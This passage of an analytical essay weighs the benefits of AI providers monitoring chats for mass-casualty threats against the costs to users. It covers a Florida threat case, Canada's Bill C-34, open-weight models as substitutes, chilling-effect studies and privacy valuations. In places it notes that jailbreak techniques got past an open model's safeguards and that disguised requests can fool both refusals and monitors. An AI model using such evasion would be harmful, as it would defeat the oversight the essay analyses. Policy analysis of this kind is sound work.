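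The system worked quickly, with only four days between the first message and the charge, but it is unclear whether it prevented a shooting. She may have been about to attack the office, or venting to an AI in messages she thought nobody else could read. Prosecutors don't have to show that she would have carried out the threat, because Florida law makes it a crime to threaten a mass shooting in writing.

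Arrests and convictions are a poor measure of the benefit of reporting, because a provider could report 200 people who had all made illegal threats, see every one of them convicted, and still have prevented no attacks. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to know how often people who make such threats go on to act when nobody intervenes. Police forces' long experience with threats made by letter, telephone and social media could give a first estimate.

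The Florida messages were also easy to judge, because they named a target and mentioned a weapon. OpenAI's reviewers saw nothing in Van Rootselaar's account that met their threshold. A system that relies on explicit statements will tend to find people who say what they feel and miss those who keep their plans to themselves or present them as fiction.

### Canada's proposed law

Since Tumbler Ridge, Canadian politicians have argued over whether the law should require AI companies to report dangerous users. In June, the federal government introduced *Bill C-34*, the Safe Social Media Act (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). The bill covers large chatbot services as well as social media, but it does not require companies to report dangerous users.

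The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal force. The guidelines would apply where there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Companies would not have to search conversations for harmful content. But if a user expressed an intention to kill someone, the chatbot would have to break off and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would need software that recognises such statements, so in practice the bill would require a form of automated checking (Level 1).

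It would also fill some of the gaps in the companies' figures by requiring each company to publish how many times it had notified the police and which forces it had told. The commission, but not the public, would learn the circumstances of each notification. The provisions would not require a company to find out how many notifications were well founded, which it could not do without the cooperation of the police.

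Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, called the bill a "promising step" in a statement from the B.C. government (2026), but said it lacked the clear national threshold for reporting threats that the province had asked for. She has also asked for changes to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press that existing offences and the bill would be enough.

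Other critics fear too much reporting. An Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions argues that unclear duties, backed by penalties of up to 3% of a company's global revenue, will push companies to monitor more and tell the police more. Takáts described heavy fines having the same effect on banks. The pressure to report would probably be weaker than under the mandatory threshold Sharma wants, because the guidelines would only say when a company *should* notify the police. A law could reduce the pressure further by protecting companies that follow a reasonable procedure and still miss someone.

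The bill is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that it was still before the House of Commons heritage committee. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, an account of his testimony to the committee, Geist (2026) raises concerns about how many issues the bill leaves to later regulation. The threshold for calling the police has a similar problem, since a commission that does not yet exist would have to set it.

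### How a biological plot would differ

A provider's good record on shootings would be little evidence that it could find someone planning an epidemic. Righetti's figures for more capable AI imply that about five people a year, worldwide, would have the means to attempt such an attack and would try. At its recent rate, OpenAI makes about 800 referrals a year. Even if all five people used ChatGPT and OpenAI reported them all, they would make up less than 1% of its referrals, so missing all five would barely change its overall results. Providers therefore need to publish separate figures for biological and chemical cases, even if the number is zero.

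The evidence in a conversation would also be different. The Florida woman allegedly stated an intention plainly, and a reviewer needed no special training to see why it mattered. Someone building a virus has no reason to mention killing anyone. OpenAI's mental health and behavioural experts can help judge whether an angry user is dangerous, but a virologist is needed to judge technical questions about a virus. A local police officer who can ask about a gun may likewise not recognise a dangerous experiment.

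The Canadian bill requires only a risk of death or serious injury, so it suits a slow biological project better than OpenAI's test of imminent harm does. However, the bill defines a chatbot partly by its ability to simulate a human-like relationship, which probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT but not specialised biological design software.

Some lessons from Tumbler Ridge apply to biological plots. Reviewers can misjudge a case the software correctly flagged, and a banned user can come back under another account. Both problems could be worse with biology, since a patient and skilled attacker would presumably take more care to look harmless and to hide a new account.

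The attempts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, mentioned at the start, are closer to catastrophic misuse than the shootings are. A detailed account of how Anthropic found those attempts, what it told the authorities and what investigators concluded would be more useful for judging whether the risk justifies monitoring everyone than hundreds of referrals about shootings.

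Shootings and biological attacks also differ in what a provider has to do to prevent them. A person with a gun can carry out a shooting without AI, so refusing to answer their questions may change little. Monitoring helps mainly because it may identify the person in time. Someone planning a biological attack may need the model's help, in which case refusing could stop the attack even if nobody learned who had asked.

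## How much of the risk monitoring can remove

A provider with a good detector may still remove only a small part of the risk. Some attackers never use its models, reviewers fail to stop others, and some of those it stops try again elsewhere. The risk reduction in the break-even test depends on the combined effect of all three.

### Four shares

For attackers who rely on AI, the risk reduction is roughly the product of four shares:

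*R* = share who use a monitored model × share detected × share stopped once detected × share who do not switch to something else

Each share applies only to the people counted in the one before it. Suppose half of attackers use a monitored model, the provider detects 60% of those, it stops half of the people it detects, and 60% of the people it stops give up instead of switching. Although each share is at least half, monitoring then removes only 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09, or 9%, of the risk.

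These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured any of the four for people planning mass murder, but they show where an improvement would help.

| Share | Assumed value | Risk reduction if it rose by ten points | Risk reduction if it were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a monitored model | 50% | 10.8% | 18% |
| Detected | 60% | 10.5% | 15% |
| Stopped once detected | 50% | 10.8% | 18% |
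| Do not switch | 60% | 10.5% | 15% |

Even a perfect detector would raise the total only from 9% to 15%. A ten-point gain helps slightly more where the share is lowest, but the differences are small, so the drawbacks of each improvement matter more. Stopping more of the people already detected is probably the best place to start, since the provider doesn't have to watch anyone new. For example, OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account but missed a second. Better detection, by contrast, often requires reading or storing more of what harmless people write.

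A provider acting alone can't do much about the first share. If the providers used by 90% of attackers all monitored equally well, the risk reduction would rise to 16.2%.

Raising one share can also lower another. If stricter monitoring raised detection from 60% to 80% but cut the share who don't switch from 60% to 45%, the risk reduction would still be 9%.

### Where attackers could go instead

Substitution means switching to another model, tool or method because a provider monitors the first one. For AI misuse, the most important substitute is an open-weight model, which people can download and run without any provider seeing their requests. Its developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but can't enforce those refusals after the download. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only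 a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and refused none of the risky ones it was given.

Switching matters less when the substitute is less helpful. Suppose the 40% who switch in the example get only half as much help from the other model. Monitoring then removes half of the risk they posed, so the last share rises from 60% to 80%, and the total share of risk removed rises from 9% to 12%.

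In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier, and the lag will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, but that hardly matters here because most attackers can't use those models.

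The gap is larger for cyberattacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a comparison by the research group Epoch AI, in which the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so it seems to have narrowed.

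These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they can see. An attacker may also lack the computers to run the largest models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI within a year.

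Most people who switch to open-weight models have harmless reasons. As The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out, users can save money, customise the model and keep their data away from the provider. Preferring an open-weight model is therefore very weak evidence that someone is dangerous.

### What a few months are worth

Once an open-weight model can give all the help that a particular attack requires, monitoring closed models does little to prevent that attack, even if closed models have improved further. But if each new closed model makes attacks easier or more deadly, monitoring can delay each increase in risk by roughly the time open-weight models take to catch up.

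Suppose a new model adds $100 billion a year to the expected harm, Righetti's estimate for biological attacks. If monitoring removes 9% of this harm until an open-weight model catches up three months later, and none afterwards, it is worth $2.25 billion, or $2.25 for each of a billion users. With a lag of six and a half months, it would be worth nearly $5 per user. If monitoring worked indefinitely, it would be worth $9 per user every year.

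The delay is worth more if defenders use it. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had comparable abilities five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with open-weight developers, but their estimate of the delay is close to the independent estimates.

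This head start came from restricting access. Monitoring would have given defenders a shorter one, because attackers who go undetected can still use a monitored model. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Each cost about $1,000.

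Even so, a few months can cover much of the dangerous period for software. Halstead and Righetti expected a more capable model to raise the risk from worms for up to about three months, which is less than the current lag in cyber. A three-month delay helps biological defence much less, because developing a vaccine or setting up a national system to check DNA orders usually takes longer. The delay might still make some attackers lose interest, since Righetti expects most of them to give up within months.

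### Measures that watch fewer people

Almost any safeguard also hinders harmless use. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and proposes a way to calculate it. The *value ratio* is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The *targetedness ratio* compares how strongly a measure affects misuse with how strongly it affects legitimate use. Multiplying the two gives the harm prevented for each dollar of legitimate use lost, so a result above 1 favours the measure. This is the break-even test, but it leaves out running costs and lost privacy.

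Suppose AI is worth $1,000 a year to each of a billion users, or $1 trillion in total, and misuse does $100 billion of harm. The ratio of harm to value is then 0.1, so to be worthwhile, a measure must remove a share of the harm at least ten times as large as the share of the value it destroys. If it removes 9% of the harm, it can destroy at most 0.9% of the value.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to deal with misuse later, by limiting the damage or punishing the culprit, because by then it is easier to tell what someone was doing. They make an exception where the harm would be large, later measures would not be enough, and a well-targeted restriction exists. An epidemic meets the first two conditions. Whether monitoring everyone meets the third depends on what more targeted measures could achieve.

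| Measure | Whose activity someone has to check | Effect on an attacker using an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Nobody's | Little, if the attacker can disable the refusals |
| The developer removes dangerous material from the training data | Nobody's | Some, if the open-weight developer did this |
| Only verified specialists get certain kinds of help | Specialists who apply | None |
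| DNA suppliers screen orders | Buyers of synthetic DNA | The same as on any other attacker |
| The provider monitors all conversations | Everyone's | None |

Verified access lets a model refuse dangerous questions from the public but answer them for people who need the answers, such as a vaccine researcher who has proved once where they work. A malicious biologist would also pass the check, but in Righetti's scenario for more capable AI, people with biology doctorates account for only about 12% of the extra virus releases, because they need the least help. A scheme that gave access to all of them and to nobody else would prevent the other 88%, provided nobody could switch models. Real schemes would prevent fewer, since many people without doctorates work in laboratories and some attackers would use open-weight models.

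Screening DNA orders checks for misuse at a step closer to the attack. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) describes it as a particularly effective check, because an attacker needs physical DNA to turn a design on a computer into a virus. Many suppliers already screened orders voluntarily by then. However, CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* says current screening, which compares orders with lists of known dangers, is uneven, and recommends a standardised system. Harvard's Belfer Center proposes mandatory screening of every order longer than 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of the genetic code. Suppliers would also have to verify customers and report those who fail the check. This is also monitoring, but it covers only people who order DNA, which very few AI users ever need.

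### What the experts thought safeguards could do

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a 2025 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate how much two sets of such measures could achieve together. The first would require the most advanced models to have closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse). The second would require suppliers of synthetic DNA in major economies to screen customers and orders. Neither set included searching everyone's conversations for attackers.

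The experts considered safeguards in a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk in that scenario was 1.25% a year, falling to 0.4% with both sets of measures, compared with a baseline of 0.3%. The safeguards therefore removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 89%. The study's abstract gives the risk with more capable AI as 1.5%, but that figure comes from the virology-test scenario, so the difference between it and 0.4% doesn't measure the safeguards' effect.

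That is far more than the 9% in the monitoring example, but it depends on conditions that don't hold today. Powerful open-weight models are already available, so a law requiring closed weights would apply only to later ones. The combined estimate also doesn't show how much the DNA screening would achieve alone. The scenario was also extreme, given how few novices completed the laboratory trial. After seeing the trial's results, forecasters in a later Forecasting Research Institute survey lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%.

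If other safeguards did remove 89% of a $100 billion harm, about $10.5 billion would remain. Monitoring that removed 9% of the remainder would be worth about 95 cents per user a year instead of $9, so a calculation should credit monitoring only with the harm it removes beyond what the alternatives would.

Monitoring may add even less if it misses the same attackers that refusals miss. Suppose refusals stop 80 of 100 attackers, and a monitor would detect 60 of the 100 by itself. If their mistakes are independent, the monitor detects 12 of the 20 attackers whom the refusals missed. If the disguises that fool the model also fool the monitor, it might detect only two of the 20, and a provider that advertised 60% detection would be accurate but very misleading.

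Someone whose request is refused can try elsewhere. Monitoring, unlike refusal, can identify that person and give the police a chance to stop them, whatever they use next. So some of the 80 refused attackers may still belong in the calculation, but only if the provider reports them and the police can act.

### Reasons to monitor anyway

A measure with small drawbacks can be justified even if it removes only a low percentage of the risk. Similarly, Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting drug-discovery models that could be used to design toxins helps even if some people get round the restrictions, because fewer people can then cause harm.

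Monitoring is likely to catch careless attackers, who may matter more than they seem to. Most of the extra risk in Righetti's scenario comes from people without much biological training, who depend most on the model and presumably ask it the most questions. They are also the most likely to fail anyway. By his figures, a provider would prevent one epidemic, on average, for about every 19 people without biology doctorates it stopped, even counting only those who could make a virus and were going to try. Counting the attackers caught would therefore greatly overstate the number of epidemics prevented.

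Deterrence could reduce the risk further without anyone being caught. Righetti reasons that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to try than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. If safeguards kept attacks looking difficult, much of the extra risk in his scenario might never appear. Refusals may provide most of this deterrence, but monitoring adds the fear of being identified. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that being able to trace a model's output to a user, if the police have a warrant, would discourage misuse. They also note that detection often works best when its details are secret, so a provider might announce that it monitors without explaining how. People who switch to an open-weight model because of the announcement have not been deterred.

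Monitoring also helps a provider find what its other safeguards miss. If reviewers discover a new kind of disguised request, the provider can train its models to refuse it, which also protects against later attackers whom reviewers don't notice. In the original example, raising detection from 60% to 70% in this way would increase the risk reduction from 9% to 10.5%. Reviewers can learn a good deal from flagged conversations and from tests by people who play the attacker, so this benefit is a much stronger reason for human review (Level 2) than for storing everyone's conversations under a verified name (Level 3).

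## What monitoring costs users and society

In the examples so far, monitoring that removed 9% of the extra biological risk was worth about $1 to $9 per user a year. A burden of a few dollars per user a year could cancel that benefit. Some of the burden appears in a provider's accounts, but most of it falls on users and is harder to see.

### Costs that a provider can count

Checking every exchange takes computing power. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run its model, though its newer system adds much less. Human review costs more per case. The 19 American banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey spent about $150 for each alert their systems produced. An AI company would probably spend less, because the banks' money also paid for other duties and a reviewer can read a short conversation in minutes.

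A provider can also count the requests it blocks, and experts can read a sample to see how many were harmless. If classifiers block 0.05% of requests, as Anthropic's newer system does, and each user makes 1,000 requests a year, the average user loses one answer every two years. But if all the blocked requests came from one user in 1,000, such as people who work with viruses, each of those users would lose 500 answers a year.

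The harm from wrongful suspicion falls on even fewer people. Suppose again that a police visit does $10,000 of harm to a harmless person. If all of OpenAI's roughly 800 referrals a year were mistakes, the total would be $8 million, or less than one cent per user, but each person wrongly visited would bear the full $10,000. A provider can get a rough count of its mistaken bans from successful appeals, though many people never appeal.

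Stored conversations can leak, as in two cases mentioned in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025). In December 2024 the chatbot company WotNot exposed more than 340,000 files of private chats through an unprotected cloud system. In August 2025 researchers found that Google's search engine was listing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by accident, some with passport numbers and medical records. Keeping more conversations and tying them to verified names would make a leak more harmful, though neither of these leaks came from safety monitoring. If we guess that there is a 1% chance each year of everyone's records leaking, and that the average person would lose $300, the expected cost is $3 per user per year.

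### Self-censorship after the 2013 disclosures

People who think someone is watching may avoid doing legal things. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because it consists of things people didn't do, but researchers got a natural experiment in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about NSA surveillance of the internet.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) studied 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. People viewed these articles 81 million times from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell 19%, from 2.78 million before the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance to 2.25 million afterwards. Penney used a statistical model to separate the sudden drop from the longer trend and from changes in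 Wikipedia's total traffic.

| Articles | Immediate change in views |
|---|---|
| All 48 | Down almost 30% |
| 47, leaving out the article on Hamas | Down just under 20% |
| The 31 that raters thought most sensitive | Down about 27% |
| 25 comparison articles on security agencies and similar bodies | No significant change |

The article on Hamas distorts the first result, because its readership rose sharply during two wars in Gaza. Without that article, the trend also reversed, from a rise of about 30,000 views a month to a fall of about 33,000 a month after June 2013.

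The comparison articles make it less likely that Wikipedia was simply losing readers. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had temporarily raised interest in terrorism, and that some of the later fall was that interest fading.

Alex Marthews, who ran a campaign group, and Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, studied weekly Google search data from 2013 for the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Tucker describes the first version of their study in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014). They asked raters whether each of 282 search terms might get them into trouble with the government or with a friend. American searches for terms that might cause trouble with the government fell by about 5%. In the other countries, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating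 disorder". Marthews had expected an effect, but Tucker had not. They again found a significant fall in a later version covering 41 countries.

These averages may hide large differences between people. The Brennan Center's *What Americans Actually Do When Government Watching* reports substantial changes in how journalists, lawyers, writers and American Muslims work and live. But Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* cites a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7% believed the government was monitoring them and 89.1% said they hadn't changed what they did online. Both findings can be true if only a minority changes its behavior substantially.

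A recent experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks. Each prompt included a news article on a sensitive subject, and a random 70% of the prompts drew attention to data collection. For example, one article covered new abortion bans in American states, and the data-collection version covered women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans. After reading about data collection, people were 0.17 points less comfortable sharing an opinion online, on a five-point scale. Their odds of being comfortable fell by 13% for looking up the subject and by 23% for disclosing something personal.

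The effects are small, and the treatment was weak. The participants already felt watched, and the articles raised that feeling by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. People who happened to get more of the articles over the six weeks weren't consistently less comfortable overall. The experiment therefore measures the effect of reminding people that they are watched, not of monitoring them for years.

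### What people tell a chatbot

The most useful experiment would be to tell a random half of a chatbot's users that staff may read their conversations, then compare what the two halves type. Nobody seems to have run it, and the nearest studies are small and rely on self-reports. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), most participants said they did nothing to protect their privacy, and almost all said they disclosed more when the chatbot seemed to understand them. A few used only text because they thought they gave away too much when speaking. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said using a privacy panel had made them more careful about what they sent to chatbots.

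If monitoring made people confide less in chatbots, some of them might have nobody else to tell. According to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of young Americans have asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 91.7% found it at least somewhat helpful and 63.3% had told no one they had done so. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) found that 32% of American AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from people close to them, though DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and so has an interest in the result.

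Almost all the patients interviewed for *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health* thought it essential that a human step in if someone using a mental health app mentioned suicide or harming others. They were thinking of help from a clinician, which is different from a report to the police.

### Other uses of the same records

Once a provider keeps conversations, other people will want them for reasons unrelated to mass-casualty attacks. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a teenager who sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a conversation about his father's comments on a settlement. His own lawyer said the messages didn't affect the outcome. The Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 public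 court cases over two years, and the true number is probably higher because much evidence never becomes public. Conversations with a lawyer or doctor usually have legal protection that conversations with a chatbot lack.

These uses don't depend on safety monitoring, since chat services already store conversations. Monitoring adds to the problem when it makes a provider keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, or attach verified names to them. A provider could show the extent of the expansion by publishing how often it discloses data for each kind of case. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

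A good purpose may not make disclosure more acceptable. Tran and colleagues showed 300 American ChatGPT users short scenarios in which an outside organisation received their conversations, and varied who received them and why. Sharing conversations for "fighting terrorism" was no more acceptable than sharing them for personalised advertising, and a government agency was no more or less acceptable as a recipient than a hospital. People do seem to distinguish between the provider and everyone else. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), participants were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using what a model had inferred about them than with the provider doing so. This suggests that sharing conversations with outsiders is worse for users than checking them internally.

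### Putting a price on privacy

Economists estimate how much people value privacy by observing their choices or by asking them. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers real gift cards. Some got an anonymous $10 card and could swap it for a $12 card that recorded their purchases under their name. About half kept the anonymous card. Others got the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 one, but only about 10% did. Both groups had the same two options, but people valued their privacy far more when they already had it.

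Surveys find a larger gap. In *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019), Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would demand $80 a month to give up that privacy. For a billion users, that is $60 billion or $960 billion a year. Whether people are asked what they would pay or what they would demand could therefore decide whether monitoring passes a cost-benefit test against $100 billion of expected harm.

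The gap has several causes. People's budgets limit what they can pay but not what they can demand. People also tend to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. Many think their privacy already belongs to them, so they refuse to pay for it and name a very high price in protest. Few people know what a company might do with their data, so selling it feels risky.

The cost of losing privacy is what users would accept in compensation if they are already entitled to that privacy, and what they would pay to get it if they are not. New identity checks or state access would take away privacy users already have, so the compensation figure, which is higher, fits better. But $960 is probably too high, because people answering a survey can name a large sum without turning down real money.

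People's behavior suggests they put a much lower price on privacy, since most take no steps to protect their conversations. Tran and colleagues found that 82% of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive, yet on average they were mildly willing to give access to their chat history in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month. They were firmly unwilling to give access to their email. But people who take no steps to protect their conversations may still care about privacy, because they may not know who can read those conversations or may have no good alternative.

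### A burden for each level

These methods give low, middle and high estimates of $0, $60 and $960 a year for the price of complete data privacy.

- **Use.** Each user makes 1,000 requests a year, together worth $1,000, and running the model for them costs $20. All three figures are assumptions.
- **Level 1.** Classifiers add 1%, 5% or 23.7% to computing costs and block 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.38% of requests. The 23.7%, 0.05% and 0.38% are Anthropic's figures, and the rest are assumptions.
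- **Level 2.** Staff read the conversations of 0.1%, 1% or 1% of users, at $10, $10 or $150 each. They wrongly ban nobody, one user in 10,000 or one in 1,000, at a cost of $1,000 each. Only the $150 comes from data.
- **Levels 3 and 5.** Storage, identity checks and staff add $1, $2 or $5 at each level. These are assumptions.
- **Level 4.** The police wrongly visit people at OpenAI's current rate of referrals, at ten times that rate, or at a rate of one user in 10,000. The $10,000 cost of a visit is an assumption.
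- **Self-censorship.** Sensitive questions make up $100 of the $1,000, which is an assumption. Under state access, users give up 5%, 20% or 30% of them, roughly matching the studies of searches and Wikipedia. How much of this happens at lower levels is an assumption.
- **Lost privacy.** Level 2 takes away 1% of the value of complete privacy, Level 3 another 10%, Level 4 another 1% and Level 5 another 50%. These shares are assumptions.

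The table shows what each level adds to the ones before it, in dollars per user a year, as low / middle / high.

| Level | Running costs, lost answers and mistakes | Self-censorship | Lost privacy | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automated blocking | 0.70 / 2 / 8.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 / 2 / 8.50 |
| 2. Human review | 0.01 / 0.20 / 2.50 | 0 / 1 / 5 | 0 / 0.60 / 9.60 | 0.01 / 1.80 / 17 |
| 3. Retention and identity | 1 / 2 / 5 | 1 / 4 / 5 | 0 / 6 / 96 | 2 / 12 / 106 |
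| 4. Reporting | 0.01 / 0.08 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 5 | 0 / 0.60 / 9.60 | 0.01 / 1.70 / 16 |
| 5. State access | 1 / 2 / 5 | 4 / 14 / 15 | 0 / 30 / 480 | 5 / 46 / 500 |

The totals already include the provider's running costs, so the break-even formula doesn't need a separate term for them. Leaks and other uses of the data have no separate column because people presumably consider them when they put a price on privacy.

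The estimates for Level 1 are the firmest because a provider can measure most of the inputs. At Level 3, the high estimate is more than 50 times the low one, and nearly all of the difference comes from the price assigned to privacy. Better accounting can't narrow that range much, but an experiment could, for example by offering some users real payments of different sizes to accept identity checks and recording how many refuse each amount.

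### Whether the losses can be added up

Many people think it is a mistake to treat privacy as a separate amount that each person owns, which is what multiplying a burden by a billion users does. Courts don't convict innocent people to deter crime. Similarly, if privacy is a right, searching someone's private conversations without any reason to suspect them wrongs that person, even if the harm is worth only a few dollars and the benefit to others is larger.

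Privacy is also partly a shared good, because one person's privacy depends on other people's. Even a careful whistleblower can't safely talk to a journalist whose conversations are all on file. If almost everyone accepts monitoring, the few who choose a private service look suspicious. Asking people how much they value their own privacy misses these effects.

Same-sex relationships and marijuana use were once illegal and widely considered immoral. Over decades, many people came to see them as morally acceptable before the law changed. Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, July 2026) that this could happen only because some people were able to break the rules and show others that the rules were wrong. If AI noticed and punished every offence, he argues, nobody could experiment in this way, and social progress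 would become impossible.

"Impossible" is too strong, since people can also change laws by arguing openly against them. But Schneier identifies a real harm that a survey of users would miss, because most of the people who benefit from a change in morals haven't been born yet or don't know they will need it. His argument is about surveillance that enforces every rule, including cameras and facial recognition. It applies most strongly to state access and to any stored record that officials can search for minor offences. It applies only weakly to software that blocks requests about making viruses more dangerous, because society has nothing to learn from letting people experiment with that.

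A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can reply that refusing to weigh privacy against safety still means choosing between them, and that the people who would die in an epidemic have rights too. The calculation can include shared harms as a separate sum for society as a whole. With a billion users, a $10 billion harm to public life would count the same as $10 per user. Refusing to add up small losses can also favour monitoring, because if a billion minor losses of privacy can never amount to a large one, they can never outweigh a single death.

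That last point answers only people who object to adding, not those who think an unjustified search is wrong in itself. But consequentialists also have a reason to respect firm limits, because officials who are allowed to override privacy whenever the benefits seem to outweigh the harms will often miscalculate. Both views can therefore support ruling out some measures in advance, as the minimum precision for police visits does, and using the calculation to choose among the rest.

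### Designs that cost less

Providers can reduce several of these burdens, but usually by giving up some detection.

| Design | Burden it reduces | Detection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Automated review that keeps nothing | Strangers reading conversations, leaks, later uses | Plans split over several sessions, and any chance of identifying the attacker |
| Summaries without identities | Staff learning about particular people | Lone attackers, who are too few to form a pattern |
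| Narrow categories | False alarms on unrelated subjects | Threats nobody listed, and dangerous work that looks like ordinary programming |
| Deletion dates | Leaks and later uses of old conversations | Slow projects, and evidence after an attack |
| Outside audit | Broken promises and the fear of them | Very little, unless published details help attackers |

Anthropic's Clio system is an example of the second design. Tran and colleagues describe it as using AI assistants to read the conversations and report patterns, so that people observe users only indirectly. A provider could learn from these reports that many accounts have started using the same trick to get past its safeguards. But if the system reports only patterns shared by, for example, at least 1,000 accounts, it will miss one person building a virus. Lowering the minimum to one account would reveal that person, but also everyone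 else.

Deciding when to delete conversations involves a similar choice. If an attack takes a year to prepare and the provider deletes conversations after 30 days, a reviewer can see only about a twelfth of the project at any time. Keeping flagged conversations longer preserves some of the rest, provided the software flags something early. A provider could also delete the text but keep a risk score for each account, which rises with every suspicious request and falls over time. This might catch someone who splits up a dangerous task, but a reviewer couldn't check what had raised the score, and the user would have trouble disputing it.

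Self-censorship is harder to prevent through system design because it depends on what users believe. In Tran and colleagues' scenarios, asking for consent, making conversations anonymous and removing personal details together raised the acceptability of sharing from about 34 to 41 on a 100-point scale, still below the neutral point of 50. Respondents also tended to doubt that their conversations would stay private. An outside auditor could give users better grounds for trust by planting test conversations and checking whether the provider detects the dangerous ones and deletes the harmless ones on time.

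## What evidence would justify each level

Monitoring breaks even when the share of risk it removes equals its total burden divided by the expected harm. With a billion users, a yearly burden of $1 per user totals $1 billion. If AI adds $100 billion a year in expected harm, as Righetti estimates for biological attacks, monitoring has to remove 1% of that harm for each dollar of burden per user. His reviewers' estimates imply about 6,000 extra deaths a year instead of 12,000, or roughly $50 billion in harm, which raises the required reduction to 2% per dollar.

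### Matching the users to the harm

This rule works only if the billion users and the $100 billion cover the same group of people. The potential attackers Righetti describes live all over the world and could use any company's model. The calculation below therefore includes the harm from all of them, and counts those who use unmonitored models as attackers whom monitoring misses.

A national monitoring law is harder to justify if the government counts only its own citizens' deaths. Roughly a quarter of Righetti's potential attackers are American, because he got his world figures by multiplying the number of American biologists by 3.5 and the other American groups by 4. Suppose an American law covered 250 million users. A quarter of the harm is $25 billion, and each dollar spent per user costs $250 million in total, so each dollar per user still has to reduce the harm by one percentage point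 to be worth spending. But Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a government that counted only their deaths would put the harm at about $1 billion. Each dollar per user would then have to reduce the harm by 25 percentage points. Countries therefore have a reason to agree on a level together, since a country that monitors its own users mostly protects foreigners.

The $100 billion figure is also based on the assumption that AI helps novices far more than mid-2025 models did in the best laboratory trial so far. Nobody has published a comparable trial of late-2026 models.

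### Four hundred attackers

To compare the levels, suppose 400 would-be attackers depend on AI and each accounts for an equal part of the harm. The shares are guesses, chosen so that automated blocking removes 9% of the risk, as in the earlier example.

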